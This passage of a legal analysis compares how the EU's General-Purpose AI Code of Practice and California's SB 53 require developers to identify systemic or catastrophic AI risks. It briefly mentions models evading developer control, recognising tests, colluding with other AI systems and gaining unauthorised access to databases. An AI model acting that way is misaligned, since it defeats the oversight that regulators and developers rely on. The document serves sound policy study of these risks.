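CDT made a stronger argument when it accepted the drafters' test and argued that some discrimination passes it. It cited research on African-American English that found larger models could be more prejudiced against the dialect's speakers even as they understood it better. The finding doesn't establish how current models behave, but it undermines the assumption that only older, weaker models are biased.

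The drafters' second reason was that other laws already dealt with the omitted risks. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment. How far data protection law applies to an AI model depends on the case.

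The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems fall mainly on the companies that build those systems. For example, a firm that uses a biased model to build software for sorting job applications must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing adequate technical information. The firm may be unable to correct the underlying model, and under the third draft it would have received little information about how the developer trained and tested that model.

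CDT's argument is stronger. The definition of systemic risk doesn't exclude harms that another law also covers. The drafters listed cyberattacks and biological weapons even though those are illegal too. CDT also pointed out that developers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer with no duty to assess such harms beforehand might still have to report them.

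Some of the reasons for a narrow list were practical. According to the open letter, the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories objected that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Building on these frameworks would therefore leave the same gaps in the Code. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that a participant at a workshop on the drafting spoke of reducing requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The signatories feared that the drafters were under pressure to shrink the Code until enough companies would sign it.

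Like rights groups, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticized the list. It wrote in *EU AI Act* that it had objected to the selected risks since the first draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

CDT (2024) had already objected to the first draft, which still listed discrimination but limited the entry to "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. It feared that the limit on scale would lead developers to neglect smaller minorities, whom anti-discrimination law is meant to protect. This tension is present in the Act, which requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the whole Union market.

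The final Code gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they search for risks, but a rights risk moves past that stage only if the developer concludes that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. In *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, Karathanasis asks whether developers might exploit the ambiguity of terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". They have no such opportunity with the four listed risks, which every signatory must assess.

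### Arguments for and against a fixed list

A fixed list gives developers a clearer task than the Act does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" does not make clear what a developer must do in practice. The list also sets the same minimum for every signatory, so none can gain an advantage by ignoring an expensive or embarrassing subject. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described managing the four risks as non-negotiable.

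A fixed list also makes enforcement easier. An official can see at once if a Model Report contains no assessment of cyber offence, but the AI Office could object to the omission of an unlisted risk only after showing that the risk meets the contested definition. A common list encourages developers to share tests, as the Code recommends, and lets the AI Office compare their reports. The comparison is limited because each company sets its own tiers, so two developers could both report that their models were below the top tier for cyber offence and mean different things.

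One objection to fixed lists is that they direct attention to past concerns. The practical considerations in the second draft give this some support, because they favoured risks that international frameworks already recognised and that someone had shown how to assess. A newly discovered danger is unlikely to meet those conditions. The drafters later removed these considerations, but all four final entries were already on the list while the considerations were in use. Once a list exists, a developer with a limited budget will probably design its tests and hire its specialists for the listed risks.

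The list also leans towards deliberate misuse. The CBRN and cyber offence entries both refer to malicious actors, and manipulation is about targeting people. Only loss of control mainly concerns unintended harm, although the CBRN entry includes accidents. Removing the second draft's entry on discrimination, which expressly excluded intentional misuse, made the imbalance worse. Systems safety engineers would find this a serious weakness, because many accidents they study happen without an attacker or even a broken part.

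Putting the list in a voluntary code creates another difficulty. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office observed that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign, and suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. As things stand, a company that has not signed the Code must still follow the Act's definition but has made no commitment to treat these four risks as meeting it.

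A list can also become outdated between the Code's regular reviews. In the third draft, the drafters recommended a faster procedure for emergencies that threatened large-scale, irreversible harm, but they had not settled how it would work. That draft also let signatories choose whether to sign an update, so a company that had accepted the original four risks could decline a fifth.

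## How does the Code make developers look for other risks?

A signatory of the Code must assess the four listed risks and, under Measure 2.1, point (1), look for any other systemic risks its model poses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "two-track approach", with the four listed risks as a mandatory minimum. On the open-ended track, the signatory compiles a list of candidate risks, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. Most of the legal argument about the search concerns that decision, because a candidate judged not to be systemic gets no further assessment of its own.

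### Compiling the candidates

The candidate risks come from the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole. The drafters took these almost word for word from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Each type is defined by what needs protecting, not by how a model might damage it. A signatory therefore starts with harms, as safety engineers recommend, although "society as a whole" is much vaguer than the losses in a typical hazard analysis.

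The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. Besides discrimination, privacy, major accidents and concentration of power, these include risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, the environment, animal and other non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes. They also include illegal, hateful or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories have to consider these examples but probably don't have to list them all. For instance, the developer of a model that produces only text could reasonably leave out intimate images.

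The signatory must consider several kinds of information. Some of it isn't about any particular model, and Measure 3.1 suggests ways to gather it, such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultations. The drafting is slightly circular, because Measure 3.1 ties the breadth and depth of this research to "the systemic risk", which the signatory hasn't identified yet. The signatory therefore gets little guidance on how far to look.

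A developer that signs the Code must also use what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, which the Code's glossary defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. To learn of incidents, the developer must review sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers. After release, it must also monitor the model, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels or rewards for people who find flaws. Before a model's first release, there is no such monitoring, so the evidence has to come mainly from the developer's own tests and from earlier or competing models.

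Lastly, the signatory must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it, and from any other initiative the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This lets the AI Office raise a new risk without amending the Code. If it published a warning that models were destabilising financial markets, every signatory would have to consider it but could still conclude that its own model posed no such systemic risk.

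### Analysing nature and sources

The signatory next analyses each candidate with the help of two further appendices. Appendix 1.2 concerns the nature of the risk. It divides the relevant features into three "essential characteristics", which are the legal tests for a systemic risk, and six "contributing characteristics". A risk has a contributing characteristic if it:

- increases with a model's capabilities or may emerge at their frontier;
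- increases with the model's reach;
- can materialise faster than safeguards can respond;
- can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- is very hard or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these six characteristics or say how many a risk should have. Presumably a risk with all six would still not be systemic if it lacked an essential characteristic, since "essential" would otherwise mean very little.

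Appendix 1.3, which covers sources of risk, is the broadest part of the search. The version that the Future of Life Institute hosts lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors, and signatories must treat the list as non-exhaustive. The capabilities include planning over the long term, using software tools and recognising when someone is testing the model. The propensities include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and collusion with other AI systems. The other factors mostly concern a model's surroundings, such as the level of human oversight, the number of users, interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment in which people use it.

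Gardhouse and colleagues point out that several of these sources match the particular dangers of AI agents, which take long sequences of actions with little supervision. The appendix also partly addresses the complaint that developers study models in isolation, because an analyst who took it seriously would ask who supervises the model and what it is connected to, as well as what it can do.

But the Code only requires signatories to use the list of sources to analyse candidate risks they have already thought of. A signatory could also use the list to find new risks, by asking how each of the 37 sources might lead to each of the five types of harm. A small team could work through these 185 combinations in a few days. Because the Code doesn't require this, a source that matches none of the candidate risks may get no attention.

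Some risks are also hard to attribute to one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how financial institutions that use models trained on similar data might react to a crisis in the same way and make it worse. Measure 2.1 covers risks "stemming from the model", and each developer could argue that its model contributed only a little. The appendix lists interactions between AI systems as a source of risk, so a developer should at least consider the problem, but no signatory has to assess the combined effect of all developers' models.

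Another gap lies between a model and the products built on it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but does too little about the systems in which the harm occurs, unless those systems fall into one of its high-risk categories. The Code narrows this gap somewhat. Signatories accept in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides the Code's interpretation, that they should consider the software into which others may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. It is doubtful how much they can foresee, because some risks, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, arise only once someone gives a model particular tools and uses it in a particular setting.

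### Three tests for a systemic risk

To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The drafters copied these tests from Article 3(65) of the AI Act without further explanation, and lawyers have read them in more than one way. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), general editor Christoph Winter said that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

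The test that a risk be **specific to high-impact capabilities** probably excludes the most candidates. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it, and the table shows how each applies to discrimination.

| Reading | When a risk passes the test | Would large-scale discrimination pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Less advanced models do not pose this kind of risk at all | No, because older models discriminate too |
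| Level of risk | The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of the risk | Only if they make discrimination significantly worse |
| Shared capability | The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models share it | Yes, it could |

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk is correct. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

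Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people and, with older models available, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected toll rises to one death a year, and under this reading the risk would probably be specific to the new model's capabilities. Now suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots causes 50 deaths a year, whether people use the older models or the new one. That harm is far greater, but it would not count as specific to the new model's capabilities because the new model doesn't change it.

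The Code's list supports this reading. Older models can already write some malicious code and answer some questions about pathogens, so cyber offence and CBRN would fail the test if it excluded every kind of risk that older models pose. The drafters listed both after considering the nature of systemic risks in Appendix 1.2, which includes this test, so they must have thought that a large enough increase in an existing risk could satisfy it.

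The reading based on shared capabilities is harder to rule out. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code lists mostly specialised capabilities, but Appendix 1.3 also includes some fairly ordinary ones, such as processing images and audio. Their better argument comes from Article 51 of the Act, which identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute. Those measures would be a strange way to pick out abilities that almost every model has. They add that the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models.

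In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities interpreting the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They suggested both this and updating the compute threshold because they expected the threshold to cover many models besides the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold could solve that problem by itself, whereas restricting the risks would also reduce how much the leading companies have to search for other risks.

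The most advanced capabilities also change over time. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a model stops counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous and people use it in the same way. Similarly, if last year's models made a certain kind of fraud easy and this year's make it no easier, a developer could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities.

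This test may also exclude some of the Code's own examples. A signatory must consider non-consensual intimate images when it compiles its list of candidate risks, yet Hacker and colleagues cite cases in which people made such images with models well behind the frontier. A developer could therefore list the risk, note that older models can also produce such images, and remove it. To keep it on the list, somebody would have to show that the newer model made the abuse significantly worse, perhaps by making the images more convincing or much easier to produce.

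Better measurement would help only in part. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability, which officials could use to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Officials could learn from this measure that a model is among the most advanced, but not whether a particular risk, such as discrimination, depends on the capabilities that make it so advanced.

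Hacker and colleagues see two possible readings of "significant impact on the Union market". The narrow reading counts only economic or commercial effects, so a developer assessing a threat to mental health would have to ask about lost working days and medical costs. This reading has some basis in the Act's legal foundation, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that defines the Union market, so serious damage to those rights can itself be an impact on the market.

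The broader reading is more convincing. The definition refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on matters such as public health and fundamental rights, which suggests that the legislators were concerned with more than commerce. The drafters of the Code evidently were too, since they told developers to consider democratic processes and non-human welfare. Still, Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because the Act seems to require an impact on the market in addition to the harm.

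Hacker and colleagues contrast "vertical" spread across the value chain, from a model into the products that companies build on it, with the "horizontal" spread among users that the Digital Services Act covers. They give the example of Grok, xAI's model, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X. The images spread among the users of one platform, so a developer might argue that the harm was only horizontal. That argument seems weak for any model that other companies can build on, because the test is whether the impact *can* spread across the value chain, not whether it already has.

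Risks from a model's use inside the company that developed it are a harder case, because there may be no chain of customers for the harm to pass along. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control regardless, but an unlisted risk from internal use could fail the test.

In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the draft Code had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wanted the most impactful providers to assess and mitigate these as systemic risks. The final Code requires developers to search for such risks, but each one must still pass the three tests. Hacker and colleagues doubt whether developers or the AI Office will give much attention to discrimination, false information and environmental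 harm in practice, because the Code concentrates on the four listed risks.

### From an identified risk to a test

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios in which the risk might occur. The signatory decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Under Measure 3.3, it then models the risk. This is essentially threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

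For this modelling, signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice. Measures 3.2 and 3.4 set the same standard for testing the model and estimating the risk. Measure 2.1, which governs the search for risks, does not mention this standard, so signatories have no equally explicit duty to use the most advanced methods when looking for unknown risks.

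This order is awkward because modelling often reveals new risks. While tracing how a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, an analyst might notice that an operator who relied on the model's advice could shut the grid down by mistake. The Code partly allows for this, since signatories may have to repeat the stages of analysis, and anything they learn about the model is relevant information when they next compile candidates. But if they never identify a risk, they have no duty to model the pathways that might have revealed it.

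Measure 3.2 requires open-ended tests, which are not restricted to a fixed set of questions, so that testers can find unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and "emergent properties" (abilities or tendencies that nobody deliberately gave it). Gardhouse and colleagues treat this testing as part of how developers identify risks. They stress the value of watching a model use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, instead of testing its replies to single requests.

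In the Code, such tests are part of analysing risks that a signatory has already identified, and they are meant to improve the signatory's understanding of "the systemic risk" in question. Every signatory must run them for at least the four listed risks. The tests could well find new dangers. For example, testers exploring cyber offence may notice that a model gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, but the measure gives them no reason to look for this.

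### How thorough must the search be?

Measure 2.1 tells signatories what to consider but doesn't name a method for finding risks. A developer could use STPA, interview outside experts or hold a brainstorming session. In principle, it could compile candidate risks in a short meeting, provided the attendees had considered the required information, and then spend months modelling the four listed risks. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, found a similar weakness across over 40 documents from several jurisdictions. They concluded that organisations get detailed requirements for the structure of a risk assessment but too little practical guidance on how to carry it out.

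One reason to leave the method open is that researchers have barely begun to test systematic hazard analysis on advanced models. Another is that a method written into the Code in 2025 might have become outdated or turned into a form-filling exercise. The drafters could still have required every signatory to choose a recognised method and justify the choice.

The AI Office could argue that other parts of the Code already require something close to a state-of-the-art search for risks. Signatories must keep their safety framework at least state of the art, and the framework must describe their processes for assessing systemic risk. The glossary defines assessment to include identification, so an outdated search would arguably make the framework deficient. This argument is supported by a recital in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the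 art, unless a less advanced process can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

A signatory could reply that the drafters wrote the standard into the measures on testing, modelling and estimation but left it out of the one on identification, presumably on purpose. That defence would be reasonable if the signatory's search were ordinary but competent, and much weaker if it were perfunctory, because hardly anyone could claim that a short meeting had ruled out every unlisted risk.

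Two further recitals encourage a more thorough search for risks. Samwald and colleagues based recital (g) on the precautionary principle, which allows people to act against a serious danger before the scientific evidence is complete. The recital applies particularly to systemic risks for which the data do not yet permit a full assessment. Under the recital, signatories should also extrapolate from current trends in how people adopt and develop models when identifying risks. For example, a developer shouldn't dismiss a risk of widespread dependence on its model just because few people depend on it today.

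Recital (i) calls for a "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim. If a signatory read one phrase narrowly to avoid assessing an obvious danger, the AI Office could object that this defeated the Code's purpose. But under the same recital, signatories should resolve doubts about the appendices in good faith by looking at the Act's definition of systemic risk, which leads back to the three tests, including the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The recitals can therefore help when the evidence about a risk is thin or the wording is unclear, but they are unlikely to bring a risk into the Code's scope if it plainly fails one of the tests.

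### Who decides, and what the AI Office sees

Signatories apply the tests themselves. Carey argues that the Act in effect leaves private companies to decide what systemic risk is, which may make regulators appear to be acting while it remains unsettled whether the risks exist and how extensive they are. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly warn that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

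Some of these decisions are political as well as technical. A company may have to judge how much damage to free expression is significant, or whether a measure that protects public security intrudes too far on privacy. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* raises this concern about EU rules that require companies to manage systemic risk. It links this to the Meroni doctrine, a line of judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice limited how far the legislature may transfer its responsibilities to other bodies. The concern is less serious if the AI Office reviews companies' decisions closely, since a signatory's opinion that a risk is not systemic does not bind the authorities. To review those decisions, officials need to know what the company decided and why.

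Measure 7.3 gives them part of this information. A signatory must describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of the five types. It must also describe and justify the systemic risks it found, and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. An official could tell from this whether the signatory consulted anyone outside its staff or considered fundamental rights.

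The measure does not expressly require signatories to list the candidate risks they rejected and give the reason for each. A company might describe its process accurately in two paragraphs without revealing that it had considered a threat to mental health and decided that older models were just as bad. This is a serious omission, because a motivated company would be most likely to hide a mistake among the rejected candidates. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to drop a serious candidate ought to qualify, but officials would have to think to ask for it.

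A model could also be on the market for about three weeks before officials can read how its developer looked for unlisted risks. If the AI Office considers that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify why the risks are acceptable, but it need not describe the search. The public may never see that description, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the summaries need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

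### When developers must search again

A search after release may find risks that the earlier one missed, since nobody can foresee every use of a new model. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". These grounds include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. An incident involving a competitor's model can be enough if the two models are similar. The update includes repeating the full risk assessment, starting with identification. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

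Under Measure 1.3, similar events can require a company to review its safety framework early. The company must check whether it followed its own procedures and whether those procedures suit the risks it expects over the next 12 months. It can use the review to fix a poor search process as well as to add the risk that the process missed.

A signatory must also update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Regular updates matter most for unlisted risks, because a harm that nobody is monitoring may not produce a recognisable incident. In any new round of risk identification, though, the signatory can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so it could keep its old list of candidate risks if it saw no reason to change it.

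The six-month rule also has three exceptions. One lets a signatory skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, which is sensible because the new model will need its own assessment. Another applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed. But a model can become more dangerous without such a change, for instance if ten times as many people start to rely on it. A material change in use is a separate ground for an update, but the developer has to notice it first.

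The last exception applies when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. The signatory compares the two models for "each identified systemic risk", so the comparison leaves out any risk the signatory missed in its original search. The signatory can then skip the six-monthly search that might have found that risk.

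## Does SB 53 require a search beyond its own list?

SB 53 does not require developers to look for new kinds of catastrophic risk. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by a closed list of three kinds of model conduct. The developer must do some searching within that list to work out for itself which capabilities could lead to each kind of conduct. Unlike signatories of the EU Code, it has no duty to start from broad types of harm and look for anything else that might cause them.

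### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain threshold. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

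- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet both the harm threshold and the condition about conduct, because the statute applies only to an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly presents the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any foreseeable risk of 50 deaths would count, whatever its cause, and developers would have to carry out something close to the analysis that safety engineers want.

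Suppose a hospital chain uses a frontier model to set drug doses, and one faulty calculation kills 60 patients. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter isn't on the list. A developer could foresee this accident and still have no duty under SB 53 to assess it.

The statute also excludes four things:

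- information from the model that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model;
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that the model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it;
- a fall in the value of shares or other equity, which does not count as property damage.

Under the first exclusion, a developer compares its model with sources such as textbooks and websites. Under the more convincing reading of the EU test that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, a developer compares its model with less advanced ones. In California, a developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because less advanced models posed it too.

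In other respects, the California list is narrower than the Code's four specified risks. It has no entry for harmful manipulation, although large-scale fraud by an unsupervised model could count as theft. Its cyber entry covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the definition would probably not cover the risk, whereas the Code covers models that make such attacks easier for people.

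### What a developer must write in its framework

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics that a large developer must address in its safety framework. The second comes closest to a search for risks. It covers the thresholds the developer uses "to identify and assess" whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't name those capabilities. A developer concerned about theft, for example, would have to decide whether to test how well its model opens bank accounts, imitates voices or hides its activity from auditors. Choosing what to test could take a good deal of imagination, but a capability counts only if it could lead to one of the three kinds of conduct.

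Most of the other topics have the same limit. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but only for assessing catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It must review the framework at least once a year and explain what would trigger an update, but it doesn't have to check whether a new kind of risk has appeared. The internal use topic also covers only catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

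The incident reporting requirement is slightly broader. A developer must report a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if it causes even one death or injury. These incidents don't have to meet the threshold of 50 people, but they still involve dangers that the legislature anticipated.

Even for listed risks, the duty is fairly weak. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary, emphasises that a developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 11 September, explains that developers must disclose "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The bill set no particular standard for doing so.

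A company could still take on a wider duty voluntarily. Large developers must follow their own frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company used one framework for both Europe and California and promised in it to search for new risks every year, California's Attorney General might argue that skipping the search broke state law. The company could answer that the statute defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the promise was not legally part of it. It could also avoid the argument by keeping its European commitments in a separate document.

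### Could the statute imply a wider duty?

A lawyer could argue for a wider duty from the word "foreseeable". A developer shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a foreseeable risk by declining to think about it, so it arguably has to make a reasonable effort to find out what its model might do. The statute also doesn't define "evading the control", and in its findings the legislature mentions catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". A careful developer would therefore consider an agent that fails to obey a stop command while running a chemical plant, as well as one that deliberately escapes.

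Outside standards might also widen the search. A developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If leading companies treated the EU Code's open-ended identification as best practice, a California developer would have to address it. But the developer might satisfy the statute by saying that it used the practice only for catastrophic risks, or by explaining why it had not adopted it.

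The legislature's findings give some further support. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control after the word "including", which suggests that these are examples from a larger group. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's lawmakers, wrote that the frameworks describe procedures for "identifying, assessing, and mitigating major risks".

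The definition of catastrophic risk outweighs these arguments. The term "means" a risk involving one of three kinds of conduct, and even a court that reads unclear words generously can't easily add a fourth. The statute's definition of a framework uses the verbs "manage, assess, and mitigate" but not "identify". In an analysis of a later AI bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the frameworks as covering "specified high-risk situations", which is closer to the text than the Legislative Analyst's summary.

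The bill's history is also evidence against a wider duty. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had previously written SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. Legislators could have reused that wording, but they enacted SB 53 without it.

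The wider reading supports a duty to look for unfamiliar routes to the listed conduct, such as a new way for agents to steal money, but not a duty to ask whether a model could manipulate voters or make hospitals dangerously dependent on it.

### How the definition narrowed

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this idea to justify listing the three kinds of conduct. It argued that each reflects a capability that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed.

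That explains why the three risks are on the list, but it is a weaker explanation of why others are not. In its analysis, the committee describes chatbots that can be more persuasive than humans. Search engines also couldn't persuade millions of people individually. The committee also warns that hospitals and banks could become vulnerable to a flaw in one widely used model. Neither danger became a separate entry in the definition.

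The list was wider earlier in the summer. The table compares the enacted statute with the 8 July version, which the same committee described in an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Part of the definition | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Enacted statute |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
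| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Publicly available information | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Loss of equity value | Not excluded | Excluded |

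The entries on weapons and evading control stayed the same. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 made the definition wider, but most of the other changes made it narrower. Removing "assist in" excluded most cases in which a person uses a model as a hacking tool. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" probably excluded harms that build up over many separate events, such as a fraud that takes a little money from each of a million people.

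Industry groups had asked for some of these changes. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations complained that the definition covered dangers that existed without advanced AI. They wanted to exclude publicly available data and "nonmaterial contribution", and the enacted statute has exclusions for both. They also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but these stayed in a narrower form. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected to evasion of human control as a highly abstract risk, but lawmakers kept that entry unchanged.

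The Chamber of Progress also claimed that the July bill required detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario". That would be a kind of open-ended search, but opponents of a bill have a reason to exaggerate its burdens. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies described much more modest requirements. They named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the risks that SB 53 aimed to address, and stressed that companies would only have to be transparent about their own methods. Anthropic, which supported the September version, praised it for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates.

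*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies' lobbying had weakened the bill. This is consistent with the committee's description of the amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also had little time to examine the final wording. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the last amendments on 5 September and the final votes on 12 and 13 September.

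The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the result because it builds rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't describe how lawmakers chose the list. The committee's September analysis classed bias, deepfakes and privacy violations as risks that had already caused real-world harm, and put loss of human control among the "less-established" ones. A statute limited to demonstrated risks would have covered the first three and left out loss of control.

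The better defence of the list is that its drafters chose the most severe risks, and evidence for some of these has grown since. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### How the list can change

Only the legislature can add to the list, and the statute's regular review does not cover the list. Under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations only about the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider factors including the views of academics and industry, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The Department could mention a new kind of risk in its report, but it has no duty to look for one or to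 recommend adding it.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and as of early December 2026 the Department does not appear to have published it. The state's register of agency reports showed no filing in August (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change who counted as a "large developer" by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations from the Department, which made the law's coverage harder to update. The change didn't make the list of risks harder to update, because lawmakers had never given an agency power over it.

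Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for use in later policy. It leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies check their claims. This could work well for the listed risks, but there will be little evidence about other risks, because developers need to report only their assessments of catastrophic risk and the incidents that the statute defines. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they must be asked why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who noticed a new kind of harm might have nowhere to report it under SB 53.

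SB 53's list doesn't clearly cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input, because a model that did this with its developer's permission would not be evading control. To deal with this danger, a state report in November 2026 recommended giving California the power to cap the practice. The Governor of California's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also included a proposal that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies.

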